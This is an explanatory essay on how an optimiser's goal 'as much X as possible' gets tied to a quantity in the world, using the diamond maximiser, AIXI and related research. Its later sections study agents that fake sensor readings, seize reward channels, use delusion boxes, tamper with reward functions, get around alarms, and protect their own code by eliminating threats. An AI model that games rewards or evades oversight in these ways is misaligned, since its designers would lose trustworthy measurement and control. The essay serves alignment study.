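# Maximising the amount of X: how an optimiser's goal is tied to a quantity in the world, and why X is hard to define

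## What a goal of the form "as much X as possible" consists of

An optimising system searches for the actions that score best on some measure. For example, a route planner looks for the shortest journey, and a trading program looks for the most profit. Many of the goals people give such systems have the form "make as much X as possible", where X is something in the world, such as paperclips or diamond. X is the *target quantity*, and the *counting rule* assigns each state of the world a number, the amount of X in it. The system has access only to its sensor readings and what it computes from them, so its designers have to define X in terms of one or the other. People who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have found this hard even for quantities that a chemistry textbook defines in a line.

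The best-known example of X is the paperclip. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom wanted to show that great intelligence can serve an arbitrary goal. He did not ask how the designers would define a paperclip for the machine.

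### The diamond maximiser

In 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, turned that question into a separate problem. *Diamond maximizer*, a page on Arbital (a former online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment), sets the task of describing a computer program that, run on a large enough computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program is allowed to use far more computing power than anyone will ever have.

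Diamond was chosen because its definition seems to leave no room for argument. If the goal were human happiness, any definition would start an argument about what happiness is, and nobody could tell whether a proposal had failed because of ethics or because of engineering. Arbital counts a carbon atom as diamond when it has covalent bonds (bonds made of shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms, and counts as carbon any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The score of a whole history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in that arrangement, with time measured along each atom's own path, as relativity requires. A program that built a diamond the size of a moon and let it burn the next day would therefore score worse than one that built the same diamond and kept it.

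The page's first version wrongly gave the number of neighbours as three, which is the arrangement in graphite, until a reader asked whether it should be four. The page leaves finer points, such as what exactly counts as a bond, to the reader, on the grounds that any precise definition will do as long as maximising it would not produce something that people would refuse to call diamond.

The problem remains unsolved even without human values, so their complexity cannot be the whole difficulty. In the full version, the program runs on a physical computer, so it could damage or rewrite itself, and it may meet other agents that predict its behaviour. Arbital also describes an "unreflective" version that removes these obstacles. In that version, an impermeable wall separates the computer from the rest of the universe except for its inputs and outputs, and no other agent models it. The remaining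 difficulty seems to be *ontology identification*, which means connecting the goal to a model of the world when the designers do not know in advance what form that model will take. One commenter on the page doubted that diamond is much easier than the things people care about. If the commenter is right, diamond is a poor intermediate step towards those things, though it would still show where much of the difficulty lies.

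### The parts of the formula

In this literature, an *agent* is anything that takes in inputs and puts out actions in a repeating cycle. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the cycle in its simplest form. The agent acts, for instance by moving a limb. The environment then sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a *reward*, a number that signals how well the agent is doing. In chess, the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) uses the common term *percept* for the observation and reward together.

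An agent does not directly observe the state of its environment. The article *environmental goals* gives an example in which the designers want one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room and a signal from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate. Its percepts are the pixels and button presses. The apricot is part of the hidden state of the world, so the agent can at best infer that it is there.

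The system makes these inferences with its *world model*, its internal account of what produces its percepts and how its actions change things. A delivery robot's world model might hold a map of the building and a rule for how far each turn of the wheels carries it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, defines a world model as a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world, and keeps it separate from the specification, which describes which effects are acceptable. The same separation applies when X is diamond, because a world model can predict very accurately without any label on the part of it that corresponds to X.

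A *latent variable* is a quantity in the model that the system has to infer because it does not observe it. When a doctor reads 39 degrees on a thermometer and infers an infection, the temperature is the observation and the infection is the latent variable. In the apricot room, whether there is an apricot on the plate is a latent variable with two values, and the pixels are evidence about it. For a diamond maximiser, the latent variable that matters is the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, most of them in places where the agent has no camera.

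That leaves the goal. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that maximises *expected utility* picks the option whose numbers, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest average. Suppose furnace A turns out 10 grams of diamond every time, while furnace B turns out 30 grams half the time and nothing otherwise. B's expected output is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 grams, so an agent that maximises expected diamond chooses B. Write N for the counting rule and π for a *policy*, a complete rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible run of percepts. The goal "as much X as possible" then becomes:

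choose the policy π that maximises E[N(world) | π]

The E stands for the expected value, which unpacks into a sum over possible histories of the world, w:

E[N(world) | π] = Σ P(w | π) × N(w)

The probabilities P come from the world model, N comes from the designers, and the system uses its competence to search for the best π. The form is very general. Hutter's longer treatment, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from the claim that every task that needs intelligence can be framed as maximising some expected utility.

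N takes a world as its input, but the agent has only percepts and a model. The model's variables may or may not include anything a chemist would recognise as carbon.

### AIXI and unlimited computing power

Theorists most often study this formula using AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses about its environment are all the computer programs that take in actions and output observations and rewards, and shorter programs start with more weight. AIXI drops the programs whose output disagrees with what it has received so far. It then takes the action that leads to the highest total reward, averaged over the surviving programs and taking into account what it might do later. No other agent earns more expected reward under that weighting (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*), although another agent may do better in a particular environment. No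 computer can run AIXI. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, an unrealistic case that a student has to understand before anything more complicated.

Theorists study an agent with unlimited computing power because, if a method fails even then, a shortage of computing power can't be the reason. The article *unbounded analysis* illustrates this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game, because the position on the board does not determine a player's next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves. It was hopelessly slow, and another 47 years passed before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what work a chess machine had to do. Alignment theorists are still in Poe's position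 on diamond. They are missing an idea, because nobody has written a program that would succeed even on an impossibly large computer.

With this method, nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would have caught can go unnoticed, and a theorist can simplify away exactly the part that was confusing. AIXI can also fail for reasons other than its goal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a result by Jan Leike and Hutter that AIXI may never come to act well if its initial weighting is badly chosen. Under their "dogmatic" weighting, for example, the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of its environment, because all its hypotheses are computable and it is not. If an AIXI-like agent fails to make diamond, a theorist therefore has to check whether the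 failure comes from the definition of diamond or from one of these defects.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, still treat AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They see some support for the view that training large models on internet text approximates AIXI's predictor with limited resources, but concede that a significant gap remains between the theory and the systems people build today. The gap matters less for defining X, because a trained network also receives percepts and lacks direct access to the world, so its designers face the same choice about where to put N.

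### Where the counting rule can go

They can define N over percepts. The diamond maximiser would then try to maximise the number of diamond-coloured pixels in its camera image, the reading on a scale, or the reward that an inspector sends after looking at the day's output. AIXI is defined this way, with reward as the quantity. In the apricot room, this approach works as long as putting a real apricot on the plate is the only way to get the button pressed.

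Designers can define N over the world model, so that it depends on the latent variable for diamond and not on images of diamond. This comes closest to what the formula specifies, but it requires a model in which someone can find that variable. Nobody can simply give AIXI the goal of maximising diamonds, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no labelled place for carbon.

Or they can leave N to a learned detector, a network that they train on examples of diamond and non-diamond until it sorts new cases correctly. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI some objects and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The teacher has the fruit itself in mind, but the training data contain only webcam images of it.

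It matters how the agent uses N, as well as where N is located. *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts agents that predict the reward they will receive with agents that apply their present utility function to the future they predict. If a plan would rewrite the counting rule to return a million for an empty room, the first kind of agent predicts a reward of a million and rates the plan highly. The second kind scores the predicted room by its present rule, finds no diamond, and rates the plan at zero. This is an improvement, but it still requires a rule that can recognise diamond in a predicted room.

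### What the designers meant, what the formula specifies, what the system pursues

Discussions of goals like these often confuse three things that can differ: what the designers meant, what their formula specifies, and what the system they built pursues.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. This is fairly easy for a task like picking the image tiles that contain a traffic light, but hard for most tasks. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) distinguishes the *ideal specification*, which the designers intended, from the *design specification*, which they implemented, and describes misspecification as a gap between the two. The early version of the diamond problem had such a gap, because its author meant diamond but specified three neighbours, which describes something closer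 to graphite.

A correct formula does not determine what a trained system will pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a small grid world. An agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. When the researchers then ran it for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on episodes of that length. Training on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, removed the problem.

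*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) compares a policy's value under the stated human objective with its value under the specified criterion, and points out that a difference between the two is not enough to establish a serious defect. The difference matters if optimising the criterion can select behaviour that violates the intention. A rule that counted every diamond atom twice would get every total wrong but change no decision, whereas a rule that counted carbon atoms with three neighbours instead of four would lead the optimiser to make graphite. If the factory did produce graphite, the engineers could not tell from that alone whether they had written the wrong number, trained a system that learned the wrong target, or bought a faulty furnace.

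## Turning "amount of X" into a number

Even if the diamond maximiser could see every particle in the universe and predict exactly what each of its plans would do, its designers would still have to write the counting rule N. The words "as much diamond as possible" leave most of that rule open. The designers have to choose a unit, a region and a period, decide which borderline cases count as diamond, and decide whether N is an amount or a proportion. Two engineers who agree completely about what diamond is could make the other choices differently and build machines that prefer opposite plans.

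Physical quantities should be the easiest to define. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) argued that the only goals we can now program that are sure to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent are those stated purely in physical terms, such as particle arrangements or energy. A general measure of "goodness" would have to assign a value to every possible arrangement of the particles in the universe. There are more than a googolplex of these (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), and most contain no stars, planets or people. A rule that counts atoms covers all of them with one short formula. Tegmark listed several quantities that seemed definable this way, including the computing capacity of the universe and the fraction of its matter in the form of humans or *E. coli*. He saw no reason to think that maximising any of them would be good for people. The amount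 of diamond would fit on his list, but defining even that takes many decisions.

### Which atoms count

Counting the carbon atoms in diamond and weighing them give almost the same ranking of plans, since the two measures differ only in that some carbon nuclei are heavier than others. Counting whole diamonds can give a very different ranking. If the agent cuts a one-kilogram crystal into a thousand stones, it has a thousand times as many diamonds and the same mass. A paperclip maximiser has to count objects, so its designers need to set a minimum size for a paperclip. The easiest way to get a high score is then probably to make every clip exactly that size.

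Chemists' definition of diamond requires more than the four carbon neighbours in Arbital's rule. The IUPAC Gold Book, the standard dictionary of chemical terms, specifies a cubic crystal structure as well as covalent bonds. It mentions lonsdaleite, a hexagonal form, only in a note, as "diamond-like". Every atom inside a lonsdaleite crystal has four carbon neighbours, so Arbital's rule counts all of them as diamond. The rule also counts most atoms in tetrahedral amorphous carbon, a hard coating material with no regular crystal structure.

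Neopentane is a colourless gas above 9.5 °C, yet about a sixth of its mass counts as diamond under Arbital's condition. Each molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, with twelve hydrogen atoms on the outside. Only the central atom meets the condition.

The rule also leaves out the atoms on a crystal's surface, which any jeweller would count as diamond. A surface atom has no carbon beyond it, so it has at most three carbon neighbours. Roughly one atom in two million is on the surface of a diamond cube one millimetre across, compared with about one in ten for a cube five nanometres across.

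How much these errors matter depends on which resource is scarce. If the agent is short of carbon, it will ignore neopentane, because only one in five of the gas's carbon atoms counts, while nearly all of a large diamond's do. But if it is short of energy, and the same energy would produce either one tonne of diamond or ten tonnes of neopentane, the gas scores higher, with about 1.7 tonnes of counted carbon. Amorphous carbon is a more serious problem because it loses few points per atom, so an agent short of energy would switch to it as soon as it took somewhat less energy to make than diamond.

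The designers could require a regular cubic arrangement for, say, ten atoms in every direction. That would exclude the gas, the amorphous carbon and lonsdaleite. But it would also exclude a thicker layer under every surface and a patch around every flaw in a real stone, and there is no chemical reason to choose ten.

The word "bond" isn't precisely defined either. The IUPAC Gold Book's *bond* entry defines two atoms as bonded if the forces between them produce a group stable enough "to make it convenient for the chemist" to treat it as a separate molecular species. A program needs a numerical criterion instead, such as a maximum distance between the two nuclei. In a quantum description, an atom may also be only partly in the bonded state, and Arbital doesn't specify how much such an atom counts.

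### Where, when and as a share of what

If N covers only the factory, the agent can raise its score by carrying in diamonds from the warehouse next door. A larger region makes this harder, and including the whole universe makes it impossible.

The region matters even more if N is a share. Suppose the region holds 100 kg of matter, 10 kg of it diamond, and the agent has three plans for the next ten years. Plan A converts other carbon into diamond at once, then keeps the total at 30 kg. Plan B makes no diamond and removes 80 kg of other matter from the region at the start. Plan C keeps the diamond at 10 kg for nine years and has 60 kg in the tenth.

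| Plan | Final amount | Yearly sum | Final share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30 kg throughout | 30 kg | 300 kg-years | 30% | 30% |
| B: 10 kg, other matter ejected | 10 kg | 100 kg-years | 50% | 50% |
| C: 10 kg, then 60 kg in year ten | 60 kg | 150 kg-years | 60% | 15% |

If N is the total amount, A beats B by 30 kg to 10 kg. If N is the share, B beats A, because 10 kg of the remaining 20 kg is 50%. B's trick of throwing other matter out of the region would fail if the region were the whole universe, although an agent that could turn matter into light would have a similar trick. C beats A on the final amount, by 60 kg to 30 kg. A beats C on the yearly sum, because 30 kg for ten years is 300 kg-years, while C's total is 9 × 10 + 60 = 150. Each of the three plans ranks first in at least one column of the table and last in another.

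Tegmark thought a truly well-defined goal would have to specify how all particles are arranged at the end of time. But the universe may have no end, and an arrangement that an AI achieves earlier will usually not last. Chess and driving to an address avoid this difficulty because they finish at a known point.

*A Somewhat Vague Proposal for Grounding Ethics in Physics*, a forum post replying to him, argued that a goal should cover the whole history of the universe, not just its last moment. One commenter suggested scoring each interval of time and summing or averaging the scores, and pointed out that even "drive there legally" is a goal about the journey. Another objected that the final state might contain the history anyway, for instance in a police officer's memory of an offence, but admitted not knowing whether two different histories could end in exactly the same state. The objection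 changes little for diamond, because if N had to reconstruct past amounts from traces in the final state, it would still be scoring the history.

Arbital's rule already sums over the history, so Tegmark's worry about a last moment does not directly apply to it. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined Tegmark's challenge as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal and that most such goals lead to similar intermediate aims. He found the resulting criticisms far from conclusive.

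The choice between sum and average makes no difference if every plan lasts equally long. It does matter if the agent can end the count early, for example by destroying the region. Suppose the region contains 60 kg of X in the first year and 30 kg in each of the next nine. The sum is 330 kg-years and the average is 33 kg. Stopping after the first year lowers the sum to 60 kg-years but raises the average to 60 kg, so an agent that maximises the average would stop.

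### When the agent is unsure

An agent that can't predict exactly how much X a plan will produce faces a spread of possible amounts for each plan, and N does not determine how to compare spreads. Most theorists compare them by expected value, which can favour extreme gambles. Suppose an agent has 10 kg of diamond and can repeatedly stake all of it on a process that triples it half the time and destroys it the other half. Each round raises the expected amount by 50%, so an agent that maximises expected value always stakes everything again. After ten rounds it has one chance in 1,024 of owning about 590 tonnes, and otherwise it has nothing. An agent that ranked plans by their worst outcome would refuse the first round, but it would also refuse any project with a chance of loss, however small.

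Designers also have to decide what the agent should assume when its world model stops making predictions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied this for a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function over whole histories instead of reward. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. A theorist can treat the missing output as the agent's death, after which it collects nothing. Or the theorist can treat it as ignorance and, using the pessimistic formula that Wyeth and Hutter examine, assume the worst continuation that the set-up allows.

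One of their examples shows the difference, with grams of diamond in place of reward. A furnace has a slow setting that makes 1 gram a day and a fast setting that makes 2, but on each day at the fast setting there is a 1/2 probability that the predictions stop before that day's output. The first day's output has a weight of 1/2, the second day's 1/4, and so on. If silence means death, the slow setting is worth 1 and the fast one 2/3. If silence means ignorance, the worst continuation still brings 1 gram a day, the smallest output possible in the example. The fast setting is then worth 4/3, so the agent switches to it.

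Death also makes the zero point of N important. A year with 30 kg of diamond scores +30 if N is the amount of diamond, and −70 if N is minus the amount the agent has yet to convert, here 70 kg. Over a fixed ten years, the two rules rank all plans the same way. But if the agent scores zero every year after it dies, the second rule makes dying attractive. Wyeth and Hutter mention that Martin, Everitt and Hutter had earlier found this kind of suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

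### Infinite totals and endless waiting

Over an unlimited future, a plan that keeps 1 kg of diamond for ever and a plan that keeps 2 kg for ever both have infinite totals, so their totals don't show which is better. Comparing running totals year by year ranks the 2 kg plan higher, because it is ahead from the start. But this method doesn't identify a best plan when starting later would improve every plan.

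*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a store of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. If the agent believes it has endless time, using the store later always looks better than using it now, so it maintains the store forever and never uses it. A diamond maximiser with the same belief would build factories forever and never make a diamond if each year it could either double its factories or use them to make diamond.

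The same work discusses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with each head. The expected prize is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. After each game, an agent that maximises expected winnings would therefore give up its prize and pay a fee to play again. It would repeat this forever, losing money each time.

An agent can always gain by waiting longer even when the reward has an upper limit. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can collect a single reward, equal to 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t. Acting at step 10 brings 0.9, and acting at step 100 brings 0.99. There is no best plan, because acting one step later would always bring more, but never acting brings nothing.

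The problem is that the utility function jumps. The longer the agent puts off acting, the closer its score gets to 1, but if it never acts, it scores 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy does exist if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of the history determines the utility as closely as one likes. A goal such as "there will eventually be a diamond the size of the Moon" isn't continuous, because no finite stretch of failure rules out success later.

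### What the repairs distort

The simplest way to keep the total finite is to set a deadline. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), the agent has a fixed lifetime and cares only about the utility it collects within it. But a diamond maximiser whose lifetime ended in 2100 would be indifferent to a fire that destroyed everything in 2101. The designers could instead keep moving the deadline forward, so that the agent always cares about the next ten years. Such an agent is *time inconsistent*, meaning that it may make a plan today and reject it tomorrow even though nothing unexpected has happened.

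More commonly, theorists use *discounting*, which gives later amounts less weight. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, 1 kg of diamond for ever is worth 10 kg-years and 2 kg is worth 20. Discounting by 0.9 per step also gives Wyeth and Hutter's waiting agent a best plan, which is to act at step 4. It then collects 0.75, although it could have collected almost 1 by waiting longer.

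The drawback of discounting grows the further ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a kilogram of diamond fifty years from now counts for about half a percent of a kilogram today, so the agent would give up 190 kg then to have one more kilogram now. Discounting also fails if growth outpaces it. For the maximiser whose factories double every year, each year of waiting multiplies discounted output by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so it still waits, at least until it runs out of matter to build with.

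The shape of the discount also affects what the agent chooses. With a constant factor such as 0.9, the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they approach. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, the weights fall steeply at first and then more slowly, so the agent's preference between rewards at two dates can reverse as they approach. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested this on a simulated agent that could stay with a small instant reward or set out for a larger delayed one. With one setting of the hyperbolic discount, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then leave, so it never left. In another run, the weights followed a power law, which made the agent more far-sighted over time, and it eventually switched from the instant reward to the delayed one.

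*Bounded utility* limits how much any amount of diamond can be worth. For example, the designers could score n kilograms as n/(n + 100), which is 0.5 for 100 kg, 0.9 for 900 kg, and always below 1. The agent with the triple-or-nothing gamble would then play at most two rounds, stopping if it reached 90 kg. The expected score of the St. Petersburg game would also be finite.

But this agent no longer maximises the expected amount of diamond. If it must choose between a certain 100 kg and an even chance of 900 kg or nothing, it takes the 100 kg, because that has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.45. The gamble's expected yield is 450 kg. The 100 in the formula sets how cautious the agent is, and nothing about diamond determines what that number should be. A hard cap at ten kilograms would change the goal to "make ten", which has its own problems under strong optimisation.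 A bound also doesn't prevent endless waiting. The reward in Wyeth and Hutter's example never exceeds 1, but without discounting the agent still does better by waiting one more step.

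## Defining X by sensor readings or reward

The simplest way to give a machine the goal of making diamond is to define N over its percepts, such as camera pixels or a reward from an inspector. The agent then maximises E[N(percepts) | π] instead of E[N(world) | π]. Nobody has to find carbon in the agent's world model or even know what form the model takes. The method also suits *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

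### The apricot on the plate

In the apricot room, maximising presses of the observer's button works well as long as the agent can do little except move fruit around. The article *environmental goals* lists four ways this goal can fail once the agent can do more. The agent could fool the observer with easily made fake apricots, or take control of the button. It could also change what signal a press sends, or take over the reward channel and supply the signal itself. In each case, the agent gets the percept its designers told it to maximise, even though there is no apricot on the plate.

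Whether the agent can take these shortcuts depends on its abilities, so the goal can pass every test and then fail when the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the agent has 100 hours, each press of the button requires a new apricot, and fetching one takes 10 hours. The agent gets ten presses by fetching ten apricots. If it then learns to make a convincing wax apricot in 2 hours, it can get fifty presses in the same time without fetching any real apricots, even though the reward rule hasn't changed.

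Yudkowsky turns this into a toy problem for an experiment that nobody had run when he wrote the article. The agent's actions are lists of numbers, and at first the experimenters limit each number to between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits, the agent can affect only some of the variables that describe its environment, and its reward equals the variable that represents the apricot. When the experimenters lift the limits, the agent can also change variables that had stayed at zero, and some of their settings bring reward more easily than apricots do. Yudkowsky expected that an agent trained by standard methods would make apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier sources later. A real solution would have to use the new actions to make apricots more effectively. Without that condition, the experimenters could pass the test by turning off the agent's learning after the first phase.

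### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the extreme case of an agent that can rewrite its own inputs in any way. They placed an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, between the environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, an instruction to the environment and a small program for the box. The environment sends out an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The program initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always shows a vault full of diamonds, or a reward of 1. The box represents any real-world shortcut that lets an agent alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

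Ring and Orseau compared four variants of AIXI with different utility functions. The reward-seeking agent adds up its rewards, each between 0 and 1, over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 every time. It can leave the rest of its input unchanged, so it still sees the world accurately.

The goal-seeking agent scores one point the first time its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. It uses the box too, and may need very little evidence that the box exists. Suppose three observations of a full vault would satisfy the goal, but filling the vault takes ten actions. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, faking the observations is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and filling the vault is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. Faking is better once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

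The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. It sets the box to produce something predictable, such as endless zeros, which cuts it off from the world. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because it can learn little about the world outside the box from a program it wrote itself.

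Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent was the only one of the four that behaved as its designers intended, and that it might be the best basis for a general AI. But its utility function places no value on making diamond or anything else. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard objected that this function is too specialised for the variety of agents people will want to build.

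Hibbard also restated the argument about the reward-seeking agent in a form that shows how sure the agent must be before it uses the box. Let r be the average reward that the agent expects without using the box, in a world where the box exists. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and no less than 0 when it doesn't. Trying is therefore worth at least

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

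If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists. When the box doesn't exist, its reward can't exceed 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

rP + (1 − P)

Using the box is certainly better when P > rP + 1 − P. Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.8 uses the box once it is more than about 83% (1/1.2) sure that the box exists. For an agent that earns 0.5, the threshold is 67%. An agent that does better at its task has to be surer, but the threshold stays below 100% as long as its average reward is below 1. If the box exists, the agent can become as sure of this as necessary by exploring.

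The agent switches at this threshold at the latest. The threshold is calculated from the worst outcome of a failed attempt and the best outcome of doing the task. If the task gives a reward of 0.8 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt gives none, the agent switches at 80%. If the agent loses nothing by failing, any probability above zero is enough for it to switch.

Ring and Orseau presented most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than full proofs, and Hibbard points out that the arguments are incomplete even though they look formal. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its environment, and they only expected the learning version to behave similarly. They also assumed that an agent explores enough to become sufficiently confident that the box exists. An agent that never tried the relevant actions might not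 discover the box, but designers who relied on this would have to keep the agent ignorant of how its own sensors work.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's code, so that an agent with a delusion box had something to lose. In the simple case they examined, the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent with a program that always sets its own reward to 0. The agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, for instance by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

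### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

In a real system, sensor readings usually go into a *reward function*, a program that turns them into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, later revised) distinguishes tampering with this program from tampering with the readings it receives. An agent that edits the program so that every day scores 1,000 kilograms tampers with the reward function. An agent that tapes a photograph of diamonds over the camera lens tampers with its inputs. An agent that makes graphite because someone mistakenly wrote "three neighbours" in the rule tampers with neither and only exploits the mistake.

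Everitt and colleagues used *causal influence diagrams* to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. A diagram has a node for each action, state of the world and reward, with arrows showing which can affect which. An agent, however capable, can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions through that thing to a reward. If every path from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent can gain only by making the thing more informative, like a driver who wipes a dirty fuel gauge. The diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because an agent may have no reason to tamper even where there is a path.

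In the example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area in a grid world. The designers want it to earn a point for each diamond and lose one for each rock, but the reward function starts out the wrong way round and rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds. The table compares a standard agent with four designs meant to remove the reason for tampering.

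| Design | How the agent judges a plan | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both count +1 and collects both |
| Present function, allowing for changes | By the present reward function, knowing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present function, ignoring changes | By the present reward function, as if its later actions would follow that function too | Neither avoids the user nor touches the signs, and collects diamonds |
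| Direct learning | By its estimate of what the user intends | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts that this function would reward diamonds, and collects them |

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and considers that the function might change, has a reason to protect the function even when it is wrong. An agent that ignores possible changes lets the user correct its reward function, but it also makes no effort to protect a correct one from accidents.

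These conclusions depend on assumptions that a real system may not satisfy. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other agents can read the function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like. An agent might then change its function to win their cooperation.

Direct learning treats what the user intends as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The designers have to specify how the corrections relate to the intention, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. The agent also has a reason to collect more evidence, and might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The counterfactual design can estimate from experience how the user makes corrections, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

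Everitt and colleagues illustrated input tampering with a grid in which the agent sees only four squares at a time and can place a fake diamond in its view of each one. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward function is correct throughout but receives false readings.

One remedy is to score the whole history of actions and observations. In this grid, a rule that rewards the agent only for stepping up, then right, and then stopping would get the diamond delivered. But designers who can write down the right sequence of steps could program it directly, without an optimiser. Everitt and colleagues also considered Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which moves N from the percepts into the world model.

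Designers can combine several of these changes. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting agent would have no reason to tamper, but they left turning the designs into practical algorithms to later work. An agent that never tampers would still need a reward function that describes diamond correctly.

### Adding more sensors

The obvious reply to the apricot example is to add more sensors. A diamond factory could have a second camera, a scale, and an X-ray instrument that tells diamond from glass, and the agent would have to fool all of them to pass off a fake. Suppose making a kilogram of real diamond takes the agent 100 units of effort and fooling each sensor takes 20. Faking a kilogram takes 80 units with four sensors, so the agent cheats, but 120 with six, so it makes real diamond.

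This protection works when the goal is one kilogram of diamond, but not when it is "as much as possible". Each further kilogram takes another 100 units to make, whereas an agent that controls the sensors can make them report any amount. At two kilograms, real diamond takes 200 units and faking the readings still takes 120. The designers would need sensors that became harder to fool as the reported amount rose. Adding sensors also doesn't help if all the readings pass through one cable or program, because the agent then only has to take over that cable or program.

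A designer might add an alarm that reports whether anything has interfered with the reward. *Environmental goals* points out that the alarm is another input, and that an agent whose options keep growing will eventually be able to interfere with it too. Such an agent could, for example, put a television screen in front of any camera. Extra sensors therefore help only while there is at least one that affects the score and that the agent cannot interfere with. A sealed camera may be enough for a robot arm bolted to a bench, but not for an agent that can rebuild the factory, including whatever holds the camera. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process.

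Using a separate sensor for the reward can make tampering more attractive. If the agent navigates with the same camera that determines its reward, covering the lens stops it from seeing what it is doing. If the reward depends on a different camera, the agent can cover that one and still see.

Yudkowsky suggested using the alarm for training instead of as a permanent guard. The designers would widen the agent's options in stages, and each stage would add a new and easier way to get reward without an apricot. During the early stages, the alarm would mark these shortcuts as fakes. The designers would then switch off the alarm and check whether the agent avoided new shortcuts while getting better at producing apricots.

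He thought this was worth trying but doubted that it would teach the right goal, because the agent might learn only to avoid interfering with its own reward. He had more hope that an agent whose goal really was apricots would keep producing them if a stranger began interfering with the button.

### A perfect measurement seen through a camera

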